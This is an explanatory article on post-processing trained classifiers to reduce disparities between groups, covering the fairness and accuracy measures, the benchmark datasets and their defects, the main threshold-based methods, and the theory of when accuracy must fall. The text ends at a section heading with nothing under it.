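# Post-processing trained classifiers for fairness: when accuracy is lost, when it is gained, and how much

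## What is measured when a trained classifier is post-processed for fairness?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. A lender might use one to separate applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default, and a court might use one to flag defendants who are likely to face another arrest. Most classifiers first give each person a score between 0 and 1, which users read as the estimated chance of the positive label. They then compare the score with a threshold, often 0.5. A person above the threshold gets a positive prediction, and everyone else gets a negative one.

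A trained classifier's predictions often differ between demographic groups. In Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US census survey, 31% of men and 11% of women have a recorded income above $50,000. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, use this gap to explain why a model trained on such data is more likely to predict high incomes for men. Deleting the sex column does little to reduce the difference in predictions, because other columns, such as working hours, carry some of the same information.

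Researchers have tried to shrink these gaps before, during and after training. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight. In-processing alters the training procedure, for instance by penalizing a model that treats groups differently. Post-processing changes only the outputs of an already trained classifier (the base model), usually by giving each group its own threshold. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro gave the approach its standard form in 2016.

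The appeal of post-processing is mostly practical. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that many organizations have no access to the training of the models they use. A vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or an online service may return predictions without revealing how it made them. Post-processing works on the model's outputs, so a bank can apply it to a credit model it bought and cannot inspect. The bank does need to know each applicant's group, and to set thresholds it needs the model's scores as well as its final decisions.

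### The measures, on one small example

Suppose a classifier makes predictions for 200 people, 100 in each of two groups. Comparing the predictions with the recorded labels gives four counts per group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): label positive, prediction positive | 40 | 14 |
| False negatives (FN): label positive, prediction negative | 10 | 6 |
| False positives (FP): label negative, prediction positive | 15 | 8 |
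| True negatives (TN): label negative, prediction negative | 35 | 72 |

Everything else follows from these eight numbers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone in the group | A 50%, B 20% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 161 / 200 = 80.5% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | A 0.80, B 0.70, together 0.771 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | A 0.30, B 0.10, together 0.177 |
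| True negative rate | TN / (TN + FP) | A 0.70, B 0.90, together 0.823 |
| Balanced accuracy | (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 | 79.7% |
| Demographic parity difference | gap between groups in (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33 |
| Equal opportunity difference | gap in true positive rates | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |

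The demographic parity difference does not use the labels. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a difference of 0.30 here, because the base rates are 50% and 20%. The other two disparity measures would be zero for that classifier, because they compare error rates among people with the same label.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely when one label is rare. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model, on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients. The model predicted that nobody would default, which gave it an accuracy of 78.2% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. It also showed zero disparity on demographic parity and equalized odds, so low disparity on its own is weak evidence that a model is useful.

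Some studies report other measures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and the true positive rate, which is 0.735 in the example. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. Moving a threshold changes decisions but not scores, so AUC stays the same. Narla recorded only AUC for the base models in three of eight evaluations, so it cannot report a change in accuracy for those three. The disparate impact ratio divides one group's share of positive predictions by the other's (0.22 / 0.55 = 0.40 here), and researchers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Units also matter, because a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% is 4 percentage points but 5 per cent in relative terms.

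Papers do not use the names of disparity measures consistently. "Equalized odds difference" usually means the larger of the two gaps, but Le Quy and colleagues add the gaps together, while Chen and colleagues average them and call the result "average odds difference". *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for equalized odds difference that covers only the true positive rate. For the predictions in the example, these four definitions give 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, respectively.

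The equal opportunity difference also depends on which label is treated as positive. In COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Le Quy and colleagues treat rearrest as the positive label, while Chen and colleagues treat no rearrest as positive. Swapping the labels does not change accuracy or the demographic parity difference, but the equal opportunity difference becomes the gap between the groups' original false positive rates. In the example, it would double from 0.10 to 0.20.

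With more than two groups, researchers usually compare the most and least favored, however small those groups are. Narla's COMPAS test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One base model's equalized odds difference was 1.000, the worst possible value, when every group was included, and 0.296 when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded. The rate for a group with one member is either 0 or 1, depending on a single prediction, so COMPAS figures that keep all six racial categories are suspect.

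### What a change in accuracy consists of

Now lower the threshold for group B so that ten more of its members get a positive prediction. Suppose that four of the ten have a positive label and six do not. Four predictions have gone from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, so accuracy falls by 2 / 200, or 1 percentage point, to 79.5%. In general:

accuracy change = (predictions newly right − predictions newly wrong) / all predictions

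The identity holds for any method and any dataset, provided that both accuracies are measured on the same test records. Predictions that stay the same don't affect the change in accuracy. Since there are only two labels, every changed prediction is either newly right or newly wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot rise or fall by more than the share of predictions changed. Here post-processing changed 5% of the predictions, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 5 points, which would have required all ten changes to be mistakes.

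The same fact can be put in a form that separates the two things that matter. If a share *c* of all predictions changes, and a fraction *p* of those changes are corrections, then:

accuracy change = *c* × (2*p* − 1)

In the example, *c* is 5% and *p* is 0.4, so accuracy falls by 1 point. When *p* is close to one half, a method can change many predictions with almost no loss of accuracy, and when *p* is above one half, accuracy rises. The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on which predictions a method changes.

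A small change in accuracy does not mean that few people were affected. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, consider two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. The two may disagree on only 1% of people, if the better one corrects some of the other's mistakes and makes no new ones, or on 19%, if it corrects all 10% and gets a different 9% wrong. The paper is about updating models with new data, but the same arithmetic applies to post-processing.

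The example also shows why a claim about "performance" or "fairness" is hard to use unless it names the metric. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point, while balanced accuracy rose from 79.7% to 80.3%, because positive labels are rarer and the change correctly identified more of them. The demographic parity difference shrank from 0.33 to 0.23 and the equalized odds difference from 0.20 to 0.125. The equal opportunity difference stayed at 0.10, but group B now has the higher true positive rate.

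### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from a few public datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. Simson and colleagues found these three still dominant in 2025, and *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses all three plus MEPS, a US survey of medical spending.

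In the table below, the MEPS figures come from Chen and colleagues. The American Community Survey (ACS) figures come from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced five prediction tasks based on that survey to replace the Adult dataset. The rest are calculated from the counts that Le Quy and colleagues report after removing incomplete records.

| Dataset | Records | Positive label | Base rate | Usual sensitive attributes |
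|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | 24.8% (men 31%, women 11%) | Sex, race, age |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Rearrest within two years | 45.5% (Black 52%, white 39%) | Race, sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit | 70.0% (over 25: 73%, 25 or under: 58%) | Sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Client takes out a term deposit | 11.7% (married 10%, unmarried 14%) | Age, marital status |
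| MEPS | 15,830 | High use of medical care | 17.2% | Race |
| Law School | 20,798 | Passes the bar exam | 89.0% (white 92%, non-white 72%) | Race, sex |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 | 36.9% | Sex, race, age |
| Four other ACS tasks | 620,937 to 3,236,107 | Public health insurance; same address as a year ago; employment; commute over 20 minutes | More common label: 56% to 74% | Sex, race, age |

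Every one of these datasets has known defects, and some are serious enough to change how one should read a result.

**German Credit.** Nobody can recover the applicants' sex, because the original file combines sex and marital status in a single column, and one code covers both women who are married, divorced or separated and men who are single. Ulrike Grömping documented the problem in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found researchers still extracting "sex" from the column years later. Le Quy and colleagues also did this, so the table gives base rates by age only. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample deliberately overrepresents bad loans, so its base rate doesn't describe any real population of borrowers.

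**COMPAS.** The news organization ProPublica compiled these records from Broward County, Florida, to audit COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The label is rearrest, which depends on who reoffends and also on where and whom the police arrest. Fabris and colleagues therefore warn of label bias, meaning errors in the recorded labels that differ between groups. If the labels are biased, the accuracy and the error-rate gaps that researchers compute from them are wrong too. The file also contains clerical errors and mismatched records.

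The problem with the Adult dataset is its $50,000 income cut-off. Ding and colleagues show that in 1994 this was the 76th percentile of US incomes overall, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The large majority of both groups therefore has a negative label, which makes their labels easy to predict. A logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women. Changing the cut-off substantially changes both the disparities and the accuracy lost by removing them.

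The **Bank Marketing** dataset includes the length of the last sales call, which nearly reveals whether the client accepted the deposit. Le Quy and colleagues report that 98.5% of clients whose call lasted under two minutes declined, while 48.4% of those who talked for more than ten minutes accepted. The bank cannot know how long a call will last before making it. Simson and colleagues add that the name "Bank" refers to four different files, each with between 4,119 and 45,211 records.

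The raw MEPS file includes the counts of medical visits that define the label, and a careless user can use them as model inputs. Narla removed them. MEPS also has three versions, from different survey panels.

The **Law School** data come from a 1991 survey. Researchers use versions with 18,692, 20,798 and 22,407 records, so two results on Law School may not cover the same students. Because 89% of students pass, a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting that everyone will pass.

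The ACS tasks are much larger and better documented, but including a family's ratio of income to the poverty line as a feature can leak the answer into the income task. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also notes that the three tasks it uses share people and some features, so good results on all three are weaker evidence for a method than good results on three independent tasks.

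## How do the main methods decide which predictions to change?

The labels of new applicants are unknown, so a method has to choose which predictions to change by their scores. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. The base model gives these people a positive prediction and is right 70% of the time. A negative prediction would be right only 30% of the time, so each change loses 0.4 correct predictions on average. In general, changing the prediction for someone with score *s* loses |2*s* − 1| correct predictions on average, which is 0 at a score of 0.5, 0.1 at 0.45 and 0.8 at 0.1. Changing predictions with scores closest to 0.5 therefore loses the least accuracy, and the methods below differ mainly in how closely they keep to such changes.

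### Demographic parity: thresholds, bands and swaps

When group A has a larger share of positive predictions than group B, a method can shrink the gap only by changing positives in A to negatives or negatives in B to positives. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that accuracy falls least when the method starts with the lowest-scoring positives in A and the highest-scoring negatives in B. This amounts to raising A's threshold and lowering B's.

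They prove that no other rule is more accurate if the scores are the true probabilities, whether the gap must vanish or only stay within a set tolerance. This is because, for any share of positive predictions in a group, the most accurate choice is to give them to the highest scorers, which is what a threshold does. The result still holds under a "do no harm" condition, where nobody in the disadvantaged group may lose a positive prediction.

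At the optimum, the distance of each group's threshold from 0.5 is inversely proportional to the group's size. Closing the gap by one percentage point takes one change for every hundred members of a group, so a smaller group needs fewer changes, and each can be allowed to reduce accuracy more. If A is three times as large as B and A's threshold rises to 0.55, B's should fall to 0.35.

**Reject option classification**, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang introduced in 2012, changes predictions only in a band around the threshold, say from 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, every member of the disadvantaged group gets a positive prediction and everyone in the other group gets a negative one. This is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other. Both thresholds move by the same distance, which is the most accurate choice only when the groups are equally large.

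This method still requires a choice of band width. By default, the version in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, tries 50 widths around each of 100 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, and aims for a demographic parity difference between -0.05 and 0.05. Because the central threshold can move, the software may change predictions for people whose scores are far from 0.5, which reduces accuracy more than changing predictions near 0.5.

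**Optimal swapping** (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification*) processes a whole batch of people at once and lets the two thresholds move by different distances. The algorithm sorts A's positives and B's negatives by the penalty for changing them, lists every combination of how many to change in each group that reaches the fairness target, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. A user can also cap the total number of positive predictions, for instance when places are limited. In tests on Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS, German Credit and Law School, averaged over five types of classifier, optimal swapping left a demographic parity difference of at most 0.014. Reject option classification left between 0.045 and 0.234, partly because it overshot and put the other group at a disadvantage. Reject option classification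 was more accurate on all five datasets, by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but it removed less of the disparity. The paper gives no accuracy for the unprocessed models, so the accuracy change is unknown for both methods. Optimal swapping's disparity was near zero partly because the algorithm chose its swaps on the same records used for the test. A lender who decides on applicants one at a time would have to take thresholds from past data, and some of the gap would probably return.

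### Equalized odds: ROC curves and random decisions

Equalized odds is harder to reach than demographic parity because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups, and changing a group's threshold moves both of its rates at once. Often no pair of thresholds, one for each group, makes both rates match.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, solve the problem using each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold from 1 down to 0. The curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets a positive prediction, to (1, 1), where everybody does, and better scores bring it closer to the top left corner. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. With one fixed threshold per group, that is possible only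 where the two curves meet, and they may meet only at the two useless ends.

Choosing between two thresholds at random makes it possible to reach points that no single threshold can. If a coin flip determines whether a member of the group faces a threshold of 0.5 or 0.1, the group's rates land halfway between the two corresponding points on its curve. The coin affects only people who score between 0.1 and 0.5, since everyone above that range gets a positive prediction and everyone below it a negative one. Varying the two thresholds and the odds of the coin can produce any point in the curve's convex hull, which is the area between the diagonal and the curve after straight lines bridge any dents in the curve. Both groups can reach any point where their hulls overlap, and the method picks the one with the highest accuracy.

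The group that the model predicts less well sets the limit here, because its curve is lower and the other group's performance has to be lowered to match it. According to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), the post-processed classifier performs no better than the base model does on its weakest group, and often worse. It can be worse when the curves cross, because the limit then follows whichever curve is lower at each point. With more than two groups, all but one may need random decisions.

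Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalized odds. It requires groups to have the same true positive rate but not the same false positive rate, so each group can stay on its own ROC curve. If the scores are finely graded, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

Hardt and colleagues also describe a version for a base model that returns only decisions. It uses four probabilities of a positive final prediction, one for each combination of group and original prediction. This version is much cruder because decisions alone, without scores, don't show which cases are borderline.

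### The linear program with slack

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extend the method to approximate equality. They write the task as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. For each group *g*, the unknowns are F(*g*) and T(*g*), the false and true positive rates after post-processing. N(*g*) and P(*g*) are the shares of all people who belong to group *g* and have a negative or a positive label. The program is:

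minimize the sum over all groups of N(*g*) × F(*g*) + P(*g*) × (1 − T(*g*))

subject to:

- the point (F(*g*), T(*g*)) lies in the convex hull of group *g*'s ROC curve, for every group *g*
- |F(*g*) − F(*h*)| ≤ *r* and |T(*g*) − T(*h*)| ≤ *r*, for every pair of groups *g* and *h*

The sum is the total of false positives and false negatives, so minimizing it maximizes accuracy. Cruz and Hardt also allow the two kinds of error to have different costs. The slack *r* is the largest equalized odds difference that the user will tolerate. Setting it to 0 gives the exact method of 2016, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. The first condition is linear because every point in a hull is a weighted average of points on the ROC curve. The weights are the probabilities of applying each threshold to a member of the group.

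This invented example has two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 600 people have a positive label, and in group B, 300 do. To keep the arithmetic short, each group has only three possible thresholds besides those that accept everyone or no one.

| Group | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 66% |
| A | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 74% |
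| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 75% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 83% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 82% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 71% |

The base model uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. Its accuracy is (75 + 83) / 2 = 79.0%, and its equalized odds difference is 0.35, the gap between the false positive rates.

If both rates must be exactly equal across the groups, the shared point has to be one that A can reach, because A's curve lies below B's everywhere. The most accurate such point is (0.20, 0.70), which A reaches with a threshold of 0.6. No single threshold gives B these rates. A threshold of 0.3 gives B fewer false positives and more true positives, so the method has to make B's predictions worse. It can do this by flipping a fair coin to assign each member of B a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.1. B's false positive rate is then (0.05 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.20, and its true positive rate is (0.55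 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.70. The coin alone determines the prediction for the 300 members of B with scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Accuracy drops to 74% in A and 77% in B, or 75.5% overall.

With a slack of 0.05, B can use the threshold of 0.3 without a coin flip, because its rates of 0.15 and 0.75 are each within 0.05 of A's. Overall accuracy is then 78.0%.

| | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference | Predictions changed | Changes that are corrections |
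|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.0% | 0.35 | – | – |
| Exact equality | 0.6 | 0.5 or 0.1, at random | 75.5% | 0 | 320 (on average) | 125 (39%) |
| Slack of 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 78.0% | 0.05 | 300 | 140 (47%) |

Both versions change about the same number of predictions, but the coin flip gives positive predictions to some people with scores barely above 0.1 and negative predictions to others with scores just under 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 gives positive predictions only to people who score above 0.3.

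A little slack removes the need for randomization when the two curves pass close to each other near the best point. Each group's point can then lie on its own curve, where a plain threshold is enough, and still be within *r* of the other group's. Cruz and Hardt illustrate this with different ROC curves, also at a slack of 0.05. A little slack is not always enough. In the example above, a slack of 0.04 would still force B slightly below its curve, and some decisions would stay random. The first 0.05 of slack in that example recovers 2.5 of the 3.5 lost percentage points, but recovering the last percentage point takes another 0.30.

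In the same example, the bank loses more accuracy if it sees only the base model's decisions and not the scores. It then has to use the four-probability version, which reaches exact equality by randomly rejecting 20% of A's positives and randomly accepting 28% of B's negatives. Accuracy falls to 67.9%, a loss of 11.1 points instead of the 3.5 lost when scores are available. Studies that report results for "equalized odds post-processing" may be referring to either of these very different procedures.

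### Calibrated equalized odds

Thresholds produce decisions, but a judge or a doctor may want to read the score itself. The score should then be calibrated in each group, so that 0.7 means the same for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that if the base rates differ, a model cannot be calibrated in both groups and satisfy equalized odds unless its predictions are perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, therefore keep calibration and equalize a single measure of error. This measure can be the generalized false negative rate (the average of 1 − score among people with a positive label), its counterpart for false positives, or a weighted sum of the two.

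The procedure makes the predictions for the better-off group worse:

1. Compute the chosen error for both groups. Call the higher one *e*(high) and the lower one *e*(low).
2. Compute *e*(base), the error that the group with the lower error would have if every member's score were simply the group's base rate.
3. Pick a random share *α* of that group, where *α* = (*e*(high) − *e*(low)) / (*e*(base) − *e*(low)), and replace their scores with the base rate.

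Suppose two groups have generalized false negative rates of 0.40 and 0.30, and the second group has a base rate of 30%. If everyone in the second group had a score of 0.30, its generalized false negative rate would be 0.70. So *α* is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25, and a random quarter of the group have their scores replaced with 0.30. The new scores are still calibrated, because about 30% of these people have a positive label. But at a threshold of 0.5 they all get a negative prediction, including anyone whose original score was 0.95.

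Of the four older methods, this one takes the least account of how much accuracy a change loses, because it picks people without regard to their scores. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, assuming that the base model cannot be improved for either group. They recommend the method with little enthusiasm because they expect most practitioners to object to randomly withholding information about people. Equalizing one error rate also widens the gap in the other, as it did in their test on the Adult dataset.

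Sometimes the procedure has no solution, because even *α* = 1 would not raise the better-off group's error enough. Pleiss and colleagues found this on COMPAS when they tried to equalize generalized false positive rates. The same happens with the invented groups above if everyone between two neighboring thresholds has the same calibrated score. The generalized false negative rate is then 0.29 in A and 0.42 in B, and replacing every score in A with the base rate of 0.60 would raise A's rate only to 0.40.

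### When the sensitive attribute is off limits

All the methods so far use each person's group when making a prediction, but an organization may not know that group or may not be allowed to use it. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions explicitly based on characteristics such as race or sex. According to Lipton and colleagues, there is debate about whether this rules out group-specific thresholds meant to reduce a disparity.

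A common workaround is to use the attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues compare such models with group-specific thresholds that give each group the same share of positive predictions. They prove that the thresholds are always at least as accurate, and that the two methods are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions. A model without the attribute as an input has to shift its predictions through other columns correlated with the group, which disturbs the ranking within each group.

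Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Hair length differed between the sexes but did not affect hiring. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates came close to parity by favoring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men. If the other features fully reveal group membership, a flexible enough model can infer it and make the same decisions as group-specific thresholds. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat that model more favorably than open use of the group attribute.

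Post-processing can work without a group column by estimating each person's group from the other columns and adjusting the predictions accordingly. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) tests this approach and identifies errors in the group estimates as one source of the remaining disparity. Better group predictors reduce that disparity, and calibrated predictors gave fairer classifiers than uncalibrated ones.

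**Counterfactual model averaging** avoids the need to know or guess anyone's group. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) run the base model twice for each person, once with each of the sensitive attribute's two values, then average the scores and apply a single threshold to everyone. The model must take the attribute as an input. Averaging moves each score by half the difference that flipping the attribute makes, so predictions change only for people near the threshold or where the model depends heavily on the attribute. Arévalo and Oliva tested three types of classifier on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.4 percentage points, slightly outside the half-point margin given in the abstract. The effect on disparity was uneven: the demographic parity difference fell from 0.107 to 0.051 for logistic regression on German Credit, but only from 0.193 to 0.184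 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on Adult. One would expect this, because the method leaves all the columns correlated with the attribute unchanged. Arévalo and Oliva also claim that the remaining equalized odds difference can be at most half the average effect of flipping the attribute. This bound cannot hold in general, because flipping the attribute has no effect on a model that ignores it, but that model's error rates can still differ between groups.

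## Does reducing a disparity have to cost accuracy?

If a model's scores are exactly right and its threshold is 0.5, no change to its predictions can raise accuracy on average. Changing a person's prediction replaces the more likely label with the less likely one and loses an average of |2*q* − 1| correct predictions. Here *q* is the person's true chance of a positive label, meaning the fraction of people with the same recorded features who have one.

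This sets an upper limit on *p*, the fraction of changes that are corrections, in the formula accuracy change = *c* × (2*p* − 1). Switching someone with a *q* of 0.45 to a positive prediction is a correction 45% of the time, and switching someone with a *q* of 0.70 to a negative one is a correction 30% of the time. If a method changes 5% of all predictions (*c* = 0.05), accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points when *p* averages 0.45 and by 2 points when it averages 0.30.

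These are expected values, and results on a small test set can differ from them. Suppose a method changes 50 of 1,000 predictions, each with a 45% chance of being a correction. Accuracy should fall by half a percentage point, but in about one test in five it will rise by chance.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study a more general problem in the setting of pretrial detention. Detaining a defendant who has chance *q* of committing a violent crime is worth *q* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of detention measured in crimes prevented. When *c* is one half, maximizing total value is the same as maximizing accuracy. They prove that the best unconstrained rule applies a single threshold to everyone. Group-specific thresholds are best when the groups must have equal false positive rates and also under demographic parity, as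 Lipton and colleagues found for the latter.

A threshold rule is also best when false positive rates must be equal, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group and releases some high-risk ones. Most low-risk people would not have offended, so releasing them lowers the false positive rate enough that a larger number of high-risk people can be detained without exceeding the original rate. The new rule is better because it detains more offenders and the same number of non-offenders, and any rule except a threshold rule can be improved this way.

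Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that each of these best rules is unique, provided the scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1 without clumping at any single value. So if the single threshold violates the constraint, meeting the constraint must lower accuracy, though the proof doesn't imply that the loss is large.

### Why the last reductions cost the most

Suppose two groups, A and B, are equally large and the demographic parity difference is 0.20 in favor of A. Near the threshold, each 0.01-wide interval of scores contains 1% of each group. The table shows how to close the gap in four equal steps with the least loss of accuracy, by raising A's threshold and lowering B's.

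| Demographic parity difference | Thresholds for A and B | Predictions changed | Accuracy lost so far (points) | Cost of this step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0% | 0 | – |
| 0.15 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.550 and 0.450 | 5.0% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.575 and 0.425 | 7.5% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.600 and 0.400 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Every step changes the same number of predictions, but the last loses seven times as much accuracy as the first because it changes predictions for people whose scores are further from 0.5. Studies that enforce exact parity therefore include the steps that reduce accuracy the most.

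The pattern doesn't depend on evenly spread scores. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that the lowest achievable loss is a convex function of the fairness required, so each further equal reduction in disparity loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. For example, a coin flip for each person could decide between the base model and the best classifier with no disparity. On average, this mixture has half the base model's disparity and half the no-disparity classifier's accuracy loss. The best classifier with half the disparity must do at least as well as the mixture, and in the table it does better, losing 0.25 points instead of 0.50. The proof covers gaps between rates but not the disparate impact ratio, because the ratio for a mixture is not the average of the two ratios.

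Imposing a constraint that the base model already meets loses no accuracy. If the features fully determine the label, each person's true probability of a positive label is 0 or 1, and every changed prediction is an error. Accuracy then falls in a straight line as the disparity shrinks, so the first reductions lose as much accuracy as later ones of the same size. Menon and Williamson plot both a straight-line case and a curved one for simulated data. Real tabular data include many people with middling scores, so one would expect a curve.

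### When adjusting the outputs is as good as retraining

All this takes the base model as given. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the base model's score is the true chance of a positive label given all the features and the group, a model trained with fairness in mind from the start cannot lose less accuracy than a post-processed one.

Their argument starts by replacing each person's features with those of a random member of the same group who has the same score. People with the same score have positive labels equally often, so any classifier keeps the same accuracy and the same error rates in each group. But the new features contain no information about the original person beyond score and group. A rule that uses only score and group can therefore match the accuracy and error rates of any classifier that uses all the features.

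Real scores are only approximately right, and a second theorem covers that case:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under the constraint + 2√2 × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the model's scores are from the true chances. For people with the same group and label, the share whose score is above a given threshold may differ from the share whose true chance is above it, and *d* is the largest such difference over all groups, labels and thresholds. If *d* is 0.01, post-processing loses at most 2.8 percentage points more than the best possible fair classifier. This guarantee is loose, since the fairness constraint lowers accuracy by about 2.8 points in total in some benchmark tests. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives a more practical list of the sources of the excess loss: errors in the scores, a finite sample, and errors in the estimated group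 sizes.

The condition on the scores matters. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where post-processing fails completely. In one case, half of all people have a positive label, group membership matches the label for 95% of people, and a single other feature matches it for 90%. The most accurate classifier predicts from group membership alone, with 95% accuracy and an equalized odds difference of 1, the worst possible. If only its decisions are available, post-processing cannot distinguish between members of the same group, and satisfying equalized odds reduces accuracy to 50%, which is chance level. Yet predicting from the other feature alone would satisfy equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

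The failure disappears if the base model returns true scores. In this example, members of the first group score 0.994 if the other feature is positive and 0.68 if it is negative. The second group's scores are 0.32 and 0.006, respectively. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second gives the same predictions as the 90% classifier. Post-processing then changes 14% of predictions, and each change lowers the probability of a correct prediction by 0.36 on average, which accounts for the 5 points lost.

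Scores don't help if the model has already discarded the information needed. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, a limit on the model's complexity leads it to use only group membership, so its scores take one value per group and no threshold can recover the missing feature. They conclude that training has to take fairness into account, with post-processing as a second step. Their examples are deliberately extreme, since group membership predicts the label better than any other feature. On the Adult dataset, a model using only sex would predict a low income for everyone, because most men and most women have low incomes. A more realistic concern is a model that returns only decisions or is too simple for the data.

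Menon and Williamson derived the optimal rule for one sensitive attribute with two values, and theory published in 2026 extends it without changing its form. If the model may not use the attribute, the best threshold for demographic parity rises with the chance that a person belongs to the favored group. In the example with equally large groups, if the correction is as strong as in the table's last row, the threshold would be 0.58 for someone who is 90% likely to be in A and 0.42 for someone who is 10% likely to be. When the attribute is known, the chance is 1 or 0 and the thresholds are again 0.60 and 0.40.

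Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, prove that the best classifier still applies a corrected threshold when fairness must hold across combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together. Their result covers limits on differences and on ratios, for demographic parity, equal opportunity, false positive rates and accuracy. They used the formula to build an in-processing and a post-processing method, and tested both on Adult and COMPAS. The in-processing method often had the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy, most clearly on COMPAS. Since both methods are designed to reach the same optimum, the difference must come from estimating and fitting the models. Combining attributes makes estimation harder, since two sexes and six racial categories give twelve groups, some of them tiny.

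### Four assumptions that can fail

The conclusion that accuracy can only fall depends on four assumptions. If one of them is false, accuracy can rise.

- The scores are accurate. If group B's scores are too low, so that 55% of its members with a score of 0.45 have a positive label, then giving them positive predictions corrects more mistakes than it makes.
- The base model's threshold maximizes accuracy. A lender might accept everyone with a score above 0.3. Raising one group's threshold toward 0.5 then rejects people who were more likely to default than to repay, which raises accuracy.
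- The labels are correct. Suppose the records miss one in five of group B's true positives. A score of 0.45 that is right about the records then corresponds to a true chance of 0.56, so a positive prediction is the better bet. A test that uses the same faulty records will still show a loss.
- Accuracy is the measure that matters. The threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy is the base rate, which is about 0.25 on Adult. Take people there with a true chance of 0.40. Changing 1% of all predictions from negative to positive among them lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and raises balanced accuracy by 0.4.

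The first two are problems with the base model that a developer could fix without any fairness constraint. The accuracy gained by fixing either is real, but it is not evidence that fairness itself improves accuracy.

### Limits set by the data and limits set by the model

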